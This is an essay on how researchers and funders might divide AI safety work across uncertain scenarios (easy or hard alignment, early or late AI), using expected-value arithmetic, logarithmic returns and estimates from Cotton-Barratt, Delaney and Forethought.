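### Working on the hard case when others bet on the easy one

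Some people have used the idea of outs to argue for working as if alignment were easy, because if it is hard, humanity is doomed anyway. Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, thinks this is a mistake. She multiplies the probability of each case, hard and easy, by how much good one can do in it, and compares the results. She thinks the hard case is likely enough, and her plan for it workable enough, that she should keep pursuing that plan.

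The argument she opposes works only if research has no leverage in the hard case and some in the easy case. But if alignment is so easy that things go well by default, pretending that it is easy leads people to work where there is little left to improve.

Leake also says that people should cooperate with their counterfactual selves, meaning the versions of themselves who would exist if the facts were different. She says little about what this involves, but she seems to mean that all these versions follow a single policy. If that policy is to work on the easy problem, it suits the version in an easy world, but the version in a hard world abandons the people there.

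Her conclusion doesn't need this premise. In the earlier example, Project A is worth 0.005 and Project C, which is for Hard, is worth 0.003. If Leake's plan had a leverage of 0.02 in Hard, twice that of Project C, it would be worth 0.006 and would beat Project A. Even Project C would beat Project A if other researchers had already put one project-year into Easy and each further one added half as much as the one before, because the next would be worth only 0.0025. The premise about counterfactual selves would make a difference only if the expected values favoured the easy case. A researcher who followed it would then be accepting a lower expected value, and the premise would need its own defence.

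Leake's argument therefore depends on her two estimates, and people have challenged both. Those who say humanity is doomed in the hard case deny that her plan has any leverage there. One commenter instead denied that the hard case was likely. He said he wasn't playing to an out, because the evidence suggested to him that alignment really was fairly easy.

More researchers have since moved towards that view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough and sees "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Transformer disagrees, arguing that some of the biggest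 problems are far from solved.

These researchers have changed their estimates rather than adopted a hopeful assumption because the alternative is unbearable. If they are right, Leake's plan loses value. At a leverage of 0.02, it would be worth 0.006 if the probability of Hard is 0.3, but only 0.001 if that probability is 0.05. Garriga-Alonso's decision also shows that someone who believes alignment is easy may see little reason to work on it.

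### A test for conditioning on an assumption

Conditioning on an assumption means planning as if it were true. Someone who wants to know whether this is sound can begin by working out how likely the assumption would have to be. Let g be the project's benefit if the assumption holds, h the average harm it does if the assumption fails, and V the marginal value of the best alternative. The project is the better choice if the probability p of the assumption satisfies

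p > (V + h) / (g + h)

For Project B, with Project A as the alternative, g is 0.04, h is 0 and V is 0.005, so Middle must have a probability above 0.125. Its probability is 0.2, so B passes. The project that helps a careful company stay ahead has a g of 0.05 and an h of 0.02. It fails because it would need a probability of about 0.36.

It is better to calculate this threshold before estimating p, because a researcher who already knows which answer would save the project may bias the estimate towards it. The estimate of p has to be the product of the probabilities of all the assumptions the plan needs, and should preferably come from someone with no stake in the project. h is the hardest figure to estimate, because some of the harm may be to ways of succeeding that nobody has thought of. It should rarely be zero for a project that is hard to undo or that other people would have to react to.

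Researchers should also decide in advance what would make them drop the assumption. A team planning for Magma might agree to start again if a rival released a comparable system within weeks, since Magma would then no longer have 6 to 24 months to spare.

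## Research that helps a little in many futures

Research planned around Magma loses much of its value if the company turns out to have weeks to spare instead of months. Some research would keep part of its value either way. For example, better statistics for judging whether a safety test measures what its designers intended would be of some use whether alignment is easy or hard. Research like this has a partial effect, meaning it somewhat improves the outcome, or the chance of a good one, but doesn't determine it alone.

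Suppose the funder in the earlier example receives a fourth application. Projects A, B and C each help in one scenario. Project D is broad research that helps somewhat in all three.

| Scenario | Probability | Leverage of the targeted project | Leverage of D | Contribution to D's marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 0.01 (A) | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.04 (B) | 0.02 | 0.004 |
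| Hard | 0.3 | 0.01 (C) | 0.005 | 0.0015 |

D's marginal value is 0.0095, compared with 0.008 for B, the best of the targeted projects. A funder who doesn't know which scenario is coming should therefore choose D, even though in every scenario there is a targeted project that does more good.

D's value also depends less on getting the probabilities right. If Middle had a probability of 0.1 and Hard 0.4, B's value would halve to 0.004, while D's would fall only to 0.008. But D's lead isn't large. With Easy still at 0.5, B would overtake D if Middle's probability were above 0.26. Helping in many scenarios also isn't enough if the effect in each is too small. With half as much leverage in each scenario, D would be worth less than Project A.

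### Looking for "the scenario where my work matters"

*Different senses of alignment by default* calls the scenarios where people's choices most affect outcomes "affectable worlds". A researcher working on D who looked for such a scenario would choose Middle, where D has the most leverage. But Middle supplies only 42% of D's value. Easy supplies the same share because it is two and a half times as likely as Middle, which offsets D having two and a half times as much leverage in Middle.

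Planning for Middle alone could make D worse. Suppose a redesign would raise what D adds in Middle from 0.02 to 0.03 but halve its effect in Easy and Hard. A researcher thinking only about Middle would make the change, but the project's total value would fall from 0.0095 to 0.00875.

Asking which scenario contributes most to a project's value doesn't help much either, because the answer depends on how finely the funder divides the future. If the funder split Easy into two equally likely versions, D's total value would still be 0.0095, but each version would contribute 0.002, and Middle would appear to be the most important scenario by far.

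Small effects don't rule out targeting particular scenarios. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues for targeting on the grounds that the success curve is S-shaped, so extra progress adds most where the chance of disaster is 50%. Many prominent alignment researchers put the overall chance well below that, and the post gives this as the main reason they often focus on scenarios they would find surprisingly bad. The argument helps in choosing between projects that each help in one scenario, but it doesn't show that such a project is better than one that helps in several.

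### Four kinds of partial effect

Project D raises the chance of a good outcome slightly in several scenarios. Many precautions against disaster work like this. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* describes a model in which the chance that a disaster causes extinction is the product of the chances of successive stages, beginning with the disaster starting and then growing. Halving the chance of any stage halves the whole risk, so a precaution can help without being decisive. Its absolute effect shrinks as other people reduce the risk. If the risk is 8%, one halving removes 4 percentage points and the next removes 2.

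Other work makes a bad outcome less bad. The example has so far counted every bad outcome as 0, but a pandemic that kills one person in a hundred is much less terrible than one that kills one in three. Suppose a project raises the value of a bad outcome from 0 to 0.02 without changing its probability. Its leverage is 0.02 times the chance of a bad outcome, or 0.001 in Easy, 0.01 in Middle and 0.019 in Hard. Altogether it is worth 0.0082, slightly more than Project B. It does the most good in Hard, which the S-shaped curve gave funders little reason to target. The project would be worth nothing if the bad outcome were extinction, because extinction has no milder version.

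A third kind of contribution supplies one component, such as a dataset, a measuring instrument or part of a proof, and relies on other people for the rest. Suppose a method needs five components from five teams and would raise the chance of a good outcome in Middle by 0.1. If the other four are certain to be finished, the fifth has a leverage of 0.1 there, because the method cannot work without it. If each of the others has an independent 0.7 chance of being finished, the fifth's leverage falls to about 0.024. A component therefore becomes more valuable as other people do better, unlike a precaution, which becomes less valuable.

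Each team should be credited with the difference its work makes, given what the others do, rather than with an equal 0.02 share of the 0.1. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) describes five people who together save 25 lives, though four of them would have been enough. Equal shares would credit each rescuer with five lives. The fifth might then join the other four, saving nobody extra, and pass up a chance to save someone elsewhere.

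Finally, research can produce knowledge that redirects later work. A funder who knew the actual scenario could choose A in Easy, B in Middle and C in Hard, making each project-year worth 0.016 on average, compared with 0.0095 for D. Knowing the scenario is therefore worth up to 0.0065 for every later project-year it redirects. Suppose a one-year study has a 1 in 5 chance of identifying the scenario before the funder assigns the next ten project-years. It would be worth 0.2 × 10 × 0.0065, or 0.013, more than any of the other projects, even though it doesn't directly make anyone safer. This is an upper estimate because it ignores diminishing returns and assumes that the funder will believe the study and act on it. A 1 in 5 chance may also be generous, given Anthropic's warning that the scenarios could be hard to tell apart.

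### When success is all or nothing

Someone could accept this arithmetic and still object that people either solve the problem before the deadline or they don't, so one more project-year will almost certainly make no difference.

Only some project-years make the difference between solving a problem and not solving it, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Suppose a problem needs an unknown amount of work, equally likely to be anything up to 1,000 project-years. If other people will do 600, one more makes the difference only if the problem needs between 600 and 601, which has a chance of 0.001. The chance is the same if they will do 200. So even with a sharp threshold, each extra project-year adds the same small chance of solving the problem, and leverage is defined as an expected effect.

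Cotton-Barratt's earlier model of problems of unknown difficulty, published in 2014, rests on the same idea. He meant it for problems that need to be solved only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but it repeats a known task, so planners can estimate what it would take.

For one-off problems, spreading the probability evenly up to 1,000 project-years implies a 90% chance that the problem requires between 100 and 1,000, which assumes too much knowledge. Spreading it evenly over doublings of effort, as in the earlier formula, 1 / (z × ln(y/x)), assumes less and makes the returns logarithmic.

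The formula suits a forecast of how much work others will do before the deadline. If they have already done that work and failed, another project-year adds more to the chance of success, because the failure rules out the easier possibilities. In the earlier example, where the requirement lies between 10 and 1,000 project-years, one more project-year adds 0.11 percentage points if others are expected to do 200. If they have already done 200 without success, Cotton-Barratt's revised formula, 1 / (z × ln(y/z)), gives 0.31 points. The first figure is lower because it allows for a 65% chance that the 200 project-years will be enough to solve the problem.

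Visible progress can also mislead, because a team that has answered nine of a problem's ten sub-questions may find that the last contains nearly all the difficulty. The smooth curve is a poor guide if people know something definite about how many project-years a solution requires. If a solution must include a routine task that takes 1,000 project-years, no smaller total can succeed. If a slow method is sure to work after 100,000 project-years, there may be a large probability that the requirement is exactly that total, and the project-years that complete it would then be worth far more than the formula suggests.

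### Average and marginal impact

Someone deciding whether to join a research field needs to know the marginal impact of one more researcher. People sometimes divide the field's chance of averting a disaster by its number of researchers, but that gives the average impact. If a field of 1,000 researchers has a 10% chance of averting a disaster, the same field with 500 would probably have more than a 5% chance, in which case the second 500 researchers add less than the first 500.

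In the example with 200 project-years, the overall chance of success is 65%, an average of 0.33 percentage points per project-year. The next project-year adds 0.11 points, a third as much. Early in a field, the next project-year can add more than the average. After 20 project-years, the average is 0.75 points and the next adds 1.09, because the first ten had no chance of succeeding by themselves. In this model, the impact of one more project-year drops below the average once total work passes about 2.7 times the minimum that could be enough.

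Cotton-Barratt argued that returns to a whole research field, which contains many problems, should also be roughly logarithmic. He assumed that the problems vary widely in difficulty, that harder ones aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. Suppose a field has ten problems that take about 10 project-years each, ten that take 100 and ten that take 1,000. Each group takes ten times as much work as the one before and yields roughly the same benefit, so every tenfold increase in total effort produces roughly the same amount of progress.

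Returns can be roughly logarithmic even if researchers don't know which problems to tackle first. Cotton-Barratt simulated researchers who have no such knowledge and work on every problem at once. He used 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. If returns were exactly logarithmic, a unit of work would be worth a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. In the simulation, it was worth about a quarter as much. The approximation got worse when few problems were left.

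There is some evidence that real fields behave like this. If returns are logarithmic and resources grow exponentially, results should arrive at a steady rate. Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher, who argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that first-rate discoveries had come at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. American approvals of new drugs have followed a similar pattern. Neither case is conclusive, since Rescher's depends on what counts as first-rate, and drug approvals may have slowed for reasons other than the easy discoveries running out. Roland Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors rather than discoveries, and found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in new ones. With square-root returns, marginal impact is half the average however large the field gets, so a newcomer's impact falls less far below the average in a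 young field than in a mature one.

If there is no deadline, extra research usually brings a solution forward rather than deciding whether there is one, because the same work may be done later anyway. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt applied this to nuclear fusion. He assumed that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times the amount spent so far. Each extra dollar would then bring about $22 of expected benefit, nearly all of it from having fusion slightly sooner. With a deadline, finishing sooner matters only if it makes the difference between being in time and being late. But a deadline on an unknown date is another unknown threshold. If it is equally likely to fall in any month of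 the next twenty years, finishing a month sooner raises the chance of being in time by about 0.4 percentage points.

### Kagan and Budolfson on thresholds

Philosophers have debated small chances of crossing a threshold using the example of buying a chicken. Kagan imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold since the last order has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 chickens to be raised, an expected effect of one chicken. The size of the crate doesn't change this expected effect, because doubling it halves the chance of triggering an order but doubles the number of chickens ordered. The expected effect of one purchase therefore equals the average effect per purchase.

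Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people often know too much for this to work. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest. He would print 25,000 the next month if he ever sold more than 18,000. A buyer who knows this also knows that one more sale has almost no chance of crossing that threshold. Budolfson thinks that real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as unsold meat that goes into dog food. In his view, the chance of making a difference depends mainly on how far the present total is from the threshold.

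In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Brian Hedden accepts that arithmetic alone cannot guarantee that the expected effect equals the average. But he points out that buffers move thresholds without removing them. A shopper who knows that buffers exist, but not where the resulting thresholds lie, is still in roughly the position Kagan describes. Hedden thinks even industry experts are in that position, especially about long-term effects on investment. He makes an exception for voting, because citizens can learn from polls roughly how close an election is.

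For research, the threshold is the amount of work a problem needs, and the present total is the work that others will do. Suppose people know that a problem needs between 900 and 1,100 project-years, with every figure in that range equally likely. If others will do 200 or 1,500, one more project-year adds nothing to the chance of solving the problem. If they will do 1,000, it adds 0.5 percentage points, ten times the average for the field. So when people know roughly where the threshold is, the expected effect of one more project-year can be far above or far below the average.

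Alignment seems closer to Hedden's chickens than to Richard's T-shirts, because nobody knows within a factor of ten how much work it needs. But some research does have a buffer that keeps the total away from the threshold. A company that must pass a regulator's safety test may hire as many people as it takes to pass, so an outside researcher who helps would save the company money without changing whether it passes. Hedden concedes that Kagan's argument would fail if there were such a buffer, for example if Richard set up his business to create one. He doubts this happens in the world's meat markets, which no single producer controls, but a large company that runs its own safety programme could easily arrange it.

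*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, adds that the best reasons for an individual not to bother are equally reasons for the whole group not to. If 20 researchers together have no realistic chance of getting past a buffer, it would be odd for each of them to opt out and for their funder to support the group anyway. If they do have a realistic chance, a funder who could pay for all 20 should compare that chance with the cost of all 20, instead of considering only the next researcher.

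A different worry is that a contribution might be too small for anyone to notice. Kagan discusses an example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a torture machine with a thousand switches. Each switch increases the current by so little that the victim can't feel the change, but all of them together cause terrible pain. Hedden argues that some of the switches must increase the pain, even if the victim can't tell which, because otherwise the last state would be no worse than the first. By the same reasoning, if a thousand research projects together make the future much better, some of them must have helped, even if nobody can measure what any one of them did.

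### How to divide effort between scenarios

Logarithmic returns lead to a simple rule for dividing effort between scenarios. Let p be a scenario's probability, v the stakes, x the work that the funder pays for and e the work that others do (e is no longer the constant in the logistic formula). The value of the work on that scenario is then proportional to

p × v × ln(x + e)

One more project-year adds in proportion to the slope of this curve, which is

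p × v / (x + e)

The funder should put each project-year into the scenario where this figure is highest. As work on that scenario accumulates, x grows and the figure falls until it matches the next highest. The funder should then divide further work between the two scenarios so that their figures stay equal, and add a third scenario when both figures have fallen to its level.

In the example below, the stakes are 1 in every scenario, and other people do 100 project-years of work for Easy, 25 for Middle and 100 for Hard. With these numbers, the first project-year in each scenario has the same relative value as Projects A, B and C. The figures can only be used to compare options, because the formula leaves out a constant needed to turn them into chances of success.

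| Scenario | Probability | Work by others | Value of first project-year | Share of 15 project-years | Share of 50 | Share of 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 100 | 0.005 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 25 | 0.008 | 15 | 25 | 55 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 100 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With 15 project-years, the funder should put all of them into Middle. With 50, it should split them equally between Middle and Easy, and with 175, it should also put some into Hard. At that point, everyone's combined work totals 200, 80 and 120 project-years, in proportion to the probabilities.

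Small errors in the split do little harm. If the funder with 50 project-years gave 30 to Easy and 20 to Middle, the loss would be equivalent to wasting less than half a project-year. Putting all 50 into Middle would be equivalent to wasting about seven project-years.

The rule closely resembles an informal method that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours have used to rate causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Cotton-Barratt showed that a model of problems of unknown difficulty contains the same three factors. Scale is the benefit from a solution, neglectedness is one divided by the work done so far, and tractability is a constant that reflects how likely a solution is and how uncertain the difficulty is. The rule assumes that tractability is the same in every scenario. If the difficulty is uncertain by a factor of ten in one scenario and by a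 factor of a million in another, a project-year in the first is worth six times as much as one in the second, other things being equal.

A bigger problem is that other people's work may not stay fixed. Cotton-Barratt assumed it would stay fixed, though he noted that extra research can attract more funders or lead existing ones to leave. If another funder follows the same rule and sees 15 new project-years go into Middle, they may move money to Easy. The final balance could still be good, but the first funder would have had less effect on Middle than the table shows.

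Project D's leverage is 80% of A's in Easy, half of B's in Middle and half of C's in Hard. Suppose the funder has already put 25 project-years each into Easy and Middle. One more targeted project-year in either is now worth 0.004. A project-year on D is worth 0.8 × 0.004 + 0.5 × 0.004 + 0.5 × 0.003, or 0.0067, so D's lead over targeted work has grown. In general, once a project-year of targeted work is worth the same in every scenario, a broad project is better than any targeted one if its percentages add up to more than 100, and D's add up to 180.

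The advice is different when thresholds are sharp and people know where they are. Suppose Middle needs exactly 40 project-years and others will do 25, while Easy needs 130 and others will do 100. A funder with 20 project-years should give Middle the full 15 it lacks, because giving 10 to each would solve neither problem. A funder with only 14 should fund neither, unless someone else agrees to supply the rest. Clinical trials are often like this, since a trial with half the volunteers it needs may be unable to show whether a drug works.

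### When targeting is still the better choice

Targeting remains sensible when results are usable in only one setting. A tool for reading the internal workings of one AI architecture (the basic design of a system) may be useless on another. *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, the Future of Life Institute's summary of a grant for a project led by Cotton-Barratt, lists architecture among the things that determine which safety work is most cost-effective. If a tool built for three architectures worked only 30% as well on each as a specialised tool, the percentages would add up to 90, less than the 100 for a specialised tool on its own architecture, and the funder would do better to pay for specialised tools. Cotton-Barratt similarly thought that a portfolio of separate efforts might be better than a single strategy for both early and late AI.

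Strong conflicts between scenarios are another reason to choose among them. Suppose a campaign would make AI companies wait for outside approval before releasing a new system. In Hard, the delay would give inspectors time to catch serious faults, adding 0.03 to the chance of a good outcome. In Easy, it would only let less careful foreign rivals catch up, subtracting 0.01. In Middle, it would have no effect. Since Hard has a probability of 0.3 and Easy 0.5, the campaign's expected effect on the chance of a good outcome is 0.3 × 0.03 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.004.

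A funder can't hedge here by splitting money between supporters and opponents of the rule, because each side would undo the other's work. A weaker rule with half the effect in each scenario would be worth only half as much. The funder has to decide whether to back the campaign, and may do better to find out more first. If the decision could wait until the funder knew which scenario was real, campaigning only in Hard would raise the expected gain from 0.004 to 0.009.

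## Early or late AI: which dates give research most leverage

A funder has to choose between research for early AI and research for late AI before anyone knows which is coming. Waiting to find out works badly because people will have little time left to prepare by the time they learn that AI is arriving early, whereas if it is late, they will notice the years passing without it and can still change their plans. People have modelled this choice in more detail than any other application of leverage.

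### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt assumed in a 2015 report that nobody knows when AI will arrive, that extra work on a problem brings diminishing returns, and that the number of people working on AI safety will grow. If so, today's researchers are a large share of everyone who could prepare for early AI, but only a small share of everyone who could prepare for late AI. All else being equal, one more unit of their work should do more good if AI arrives early.

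He called AI "soon" if it reached roughly human level within 20 years, which means by 2035, and "later" if that took 20 to 70 years. At the time, almost everyone thought later was much more likely. His first model asks whether other factors could outweigh that:

value of early work / value of late work = (p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early)

Here p is the probability of the scenario and r is all the work people will do on the problem before the deadline. The last ratio has late AI in the numerator because, with logarithmic returns, one more unit of work is worth 1/r. The middle term, n, measures how relevant present work will be. People preparing decades ahead can't tell what kind of AI they are preparing for, so more of their work will turn out to be irrelevant.

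The first model assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much work others do later. The second goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that both fields grow exponentially, driven by the work already done in them. A project that makes a field 1% larger today then keeps it 1% larger for good. With logarithmic returns, being 1% larger adds the same amount to the chance of success whether AI arrives in ten years or in sixty. The later growth of the field therefore stops counting against work on late AI, and the comparison depends on h, the amount of work people have already done:

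value of early work / value of late work = (p_early / p_late) × (h_late / h_early)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work before the deadline, late to early | 5 | 10 | 1.4–30 |
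| Work already done, late to early | 5 | 3 | 1–10 |

With the median estimates, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so one more unit of work on early AI is worth about three times as much as one on late AI, even though late AI is about 4.5 times as likely. The second model gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on late AI is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

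He concluded that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than an ordinary opportunity in the other. He thought people preparing for late AI should mainly try to attract more people to the problem. The models were also weak evidence that early AI deserved more work than it was getting.

The estimates are too uncertain to support a stronger conclusion. Combining the lowest estimates of the first three ratios gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one colleague's figures to another's might reverse the answer, and that the result depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. With square-root returns, for example, if the late field were ten times as large, one more unit there would be about a third as valuable as in the early field, instead of a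 tenth. The first model's ratio would then fall from 3.3 to about 1, and early AI would lose its advantage.

The estimates are also eleven years old, and forecasts have changed a lot since then. If early and late AI were now equally likely and the other medians were unchanged, the two models would give 15 and 3, both favouring early AI. But the other medians have probably changed too, because the field has grown a great deal.

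Cotton-Barratt also asked whether people would make the right choice without a model. People like problems that are close and concrete, which favours work on early AI, but they hate looking silly. Someone who gives early AI a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing for it has a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted those years. He guessed that the fear of looking silly was the stronger influence. He also saw a danger in overcorrecting. If a field seemed confident of early AI and it didn't arrive, people might stop listening while late AI still needed attention. Ord expects some of this to happen in 2027, because many people took *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, as a precise prediction.

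### Dividing a budget between early and late AI

Suppose early AI has a probability of 0.25 and late AI 0.75, the stakes are equal, and returns are logarithmic. Other people will do 10 project-years of work for early AI and 100 for late AI. By the rule for dividing effort, the first additional project-year has a relative value of 0.25/10 = 0.025 for early AI and 0.75/100 = 0.0075 for late AI. The value is higher for early AI because late AI is only three times as likely but will receive ten times as much work from other people.

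A funder with 10 project-years should spend them all on early AI. Even then, an eleventh would be worth 0.0125 on early AI, compared with 0.0075 on late AI. Late AI becomes worth funding only after early AI has received about 23 project-years. A funder with 60 should give 32.5 to early AI and 27.5 to late AI, after which another project-year is worth about 0.0059 on either. Early AI gets more than half of this budget, despite having only a quarter of the probability, because other people have done so little work on it. With a budget above 70 project-years, late AI gets the larger share.

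Researchers can prepare for late AI after the early date has passed, which strengthens the case for starting with early AI. Suppose that 100 researchers are the only people who will ever work on the problem, and that AI will arrive in either ten or twenty years, with equal probability. If they all spend the first ten years preparing for the early date, they do 1,000 researcher-years of work for it. If AI hasn't arrived by then, they can spend the next ten years doing another 1,000 for the late date. If they instead split their time equally from the start, they would do 500 for the early date and, if AI came late, 1,500 for the late one. This comparison assumes that work for the late date loses nothing by starting late, which is untrue of research that takes a long time however many people do it.

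The example also treats the size of the late field as known, but nobody knows how many people will be working on AI safety decades from now. Since one more unit of work is worth 1/r, Cotton-Barratt points out that we should average 1/r rather than r. Suppose a field is equally likely to have 100 or 1,000 people. The mean is 550, which suggests a marginal value of 1/550, or about 0.0018. But the average of 1/100 and 1/1,000 is 0.0055, about three times as much, and nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that the field stays small.

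This correction usually favours late AI, because the size of a distant field is harder to predict. It can reverse the funder's choice. If the 100 project-years for late AI were only the average of two equally likely totals, 10 and 190, the first project-year on late AI would be worth 0.039, compared with 0.025 for early AI. The argument that plenty of people will be working on late AI by the time it matters is therefore weak without good evidence that they will be.

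### Access, understanding and the growth of resources

Another reason to prefer early AI, besides neglectedness, is that its circumstances are easier to predict. A researcher preparing for 2028 can assume much the same companies, training methods and politicians as today, but one preparing for 2045 can assume very little. Ord pointed out in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that neither large language models nor the transformer, the architecture behind them, had existed nine years earlier.

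The chance that someone uses a result, one of the four conditions for decisive research, may also be higher if AI comes early. Many people in AI safety work at or with the leading AI companies, so those companies are more likely to adopt what they produce. Forethought expects this influence to shrink over time, as governments take over some projects or the lead passes to China. Delaney adds that it is easier to move from early-AI work to late-AI work than the other way round. Cotton-Barratt argues that a catastrophe could ruin long-term preparations before they become useful.

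One advantage of late AI is that the field would have more resources. Many people in the field are young and will have more senior jobs in ten years. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by about 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large after eight more years.

Such growth is less of an advantage if everyone else grows as well. Suppose a small funder's budget and the whole field both quadruple. The funder can pay for four times as many project-years, but with logarithmic returns each is worth a quarter as much. The funder gains influence by waiting only if its budget grows faster than the field.

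People will also understand the problem better later, so work done then will be more effective. This is a reason to save money, train people or build organisations now to support that later work, but it doesn't make today's research for late AI any better.

Two of Delaney's considerations depend on how dangerous AI is. If the overall risk is low, he suggests, most disasters probably happen in scenarios where AI comes unusually early, so people who want to prevent disaster should focus on early AI. If the risk is very high, the futures in which humanity survives are probably those where AI comes late, so people who plan for the futures where success is still possible should focus on late AI.

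The first of these arguments shows where the danger is, but work doesn't necessarily help most there. Suppose the risk of disaster is 30% if AI comes early and 10% if it comes late, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 as before. Half of the expected disasters then occur in the early scenario, although it has only a quarter of the probability. But on the S-shaped success curve, multiplying each scenario's slope by its probability gives 0.053 for early AI and 0.068 for late AI, so an equally strong push does slightly more good in the late scenario. The second argument is stronger. If the risks are 98% for early AI and 80% for late AI, the same calculation gives 0.005 and 0.12, which favours late AI by about 24 to 1.

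Delaney finds it hard to say how these considerations balance out, but he thinks the reasons for acting on early dates are a bit stronger. He suggests that people should perhaps focus on the 30th percentile of their forecasts, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is around the beginning of 2029 for Kokotajlo, according to the distribution Ord quotes, and some time between 2031 and 2038 for Ord.

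A single date is of limited use, however, because people with the same forecast may have different opportunities. Delaney himself thinks that staff at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should concentrate on very early AI, and high-school students on later AI. A reader suggested estimating the leverage of specific projects for specific dates, even if only as high, medium or low. That would be more useful than a general judgment about dates, and it would show which projects have high leverage whenever AI arrives.

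### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor challenge the common view that early scenarios have the most leverage. The usual argument is that these scenarios are more neglected and more likely to lead to AI takeover. MacAskill and Taylor accept both points but think people have overlooked how good the future would be without a takeover, which multiplies the value of preventing one.

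They compare full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 scenario, software improvements would probably drive a fast takeoff, meaning a very rapid rise in AI capability. Governments would have prepared little, and the AI safety community would have plenty of money but not enough time to spend it well. By 2035, today's AI would have had most of a decade to spread through the economy, and other companies or a government project might have overtaken the current leaders. In the 2045 scenario, takeoff would probably be slower still, and AI systems about as capable as humans might be available to help with safety work for a long period.

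The authors think a later arrival of AI could make the future better in some ways and worse in others. A slower takeoff would give institutions more warning of dangers such as engineered pandemics or a coup carried out with AI, and would leave more time for progress in science and philosophy. But China would be more likely to lead, which the authors think would make an extreme concentration of power more likely. The world would also spend more years exposed to war and new bioweapons before it had AI capable enough to protect it.

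On balance, they estimate that a future without takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2027, and 55–90% more than if it is automated by 2045. So someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have equal leverage.

MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass this test. If AI comes soon, people who already understand the problem will be scarce, and there will be no time to train others. They think funders probably have more leverage in the 2035 scenario. Nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety by 2027, but by 2035 new organisations could have grown, and funders might be able to pay for AI systems to do the research. If an AI system could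 do a job once, it could do it thousands of times without anyone having to recruit more people.

The break-even point also depends on how likely each scenario is. A researcher who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one would need to cut the risk in the 2027 scenario by about 3 points, rather than 1.5, to do as much good as a 1-point cut in the 2035 scenario. The 2027 scenario also leaves less time for new work now than it did when the note appeared. More generally, the authors think work on preventing takeover has most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years, and they advise researchers to aim at the earlier part of that range and funders at the later part.

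They reach a different answer for work on improving a future without takeover, which they call "trajectory impact". They think humanity is more likely to avoid takeover, and so to benefit from such work, if AI arrives later, because people will have done more safety research and takeoff will probably be slower. They see one strong argument the other way, which is that today's systems absorb a good deal about human values from human writing, and a later kind of AI might not. They can't tell whether the work would achieve more or less at later dates. They tentatively favour aiming it at arrival dates more than ten years away, because the odds of avoiding takeover are better.

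### The guesses behind Forethought's figures

The estimates of how good the future would be come from a calculation in the note's appendix. It treats the value of a future without takeover as the chance of reaching a near-best future, which requires humanity to avoid several failures in turn. For each date, each author estimated four probabilities and multiplied them. Each probability was conditional on no takeover and on success at the earlier steps.

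| Requirement | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have influence | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Those values survive reflection and bargaining | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
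| Value of the future, as the note gives it | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

Taylor explains how she derived her figure only for the first row. For 2027, she puts an 85% chance on the United States gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. She puts a 10% chance on China gaining such an advantage, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it does. Weighted by the chance of each scenario, those risks add up to about 24%, which leaves 76%. She calls her figures in the other three rows "illegible guesses" made after thinking about the considerations. MacAskill says he feels particularly unconfident about the fourth row.

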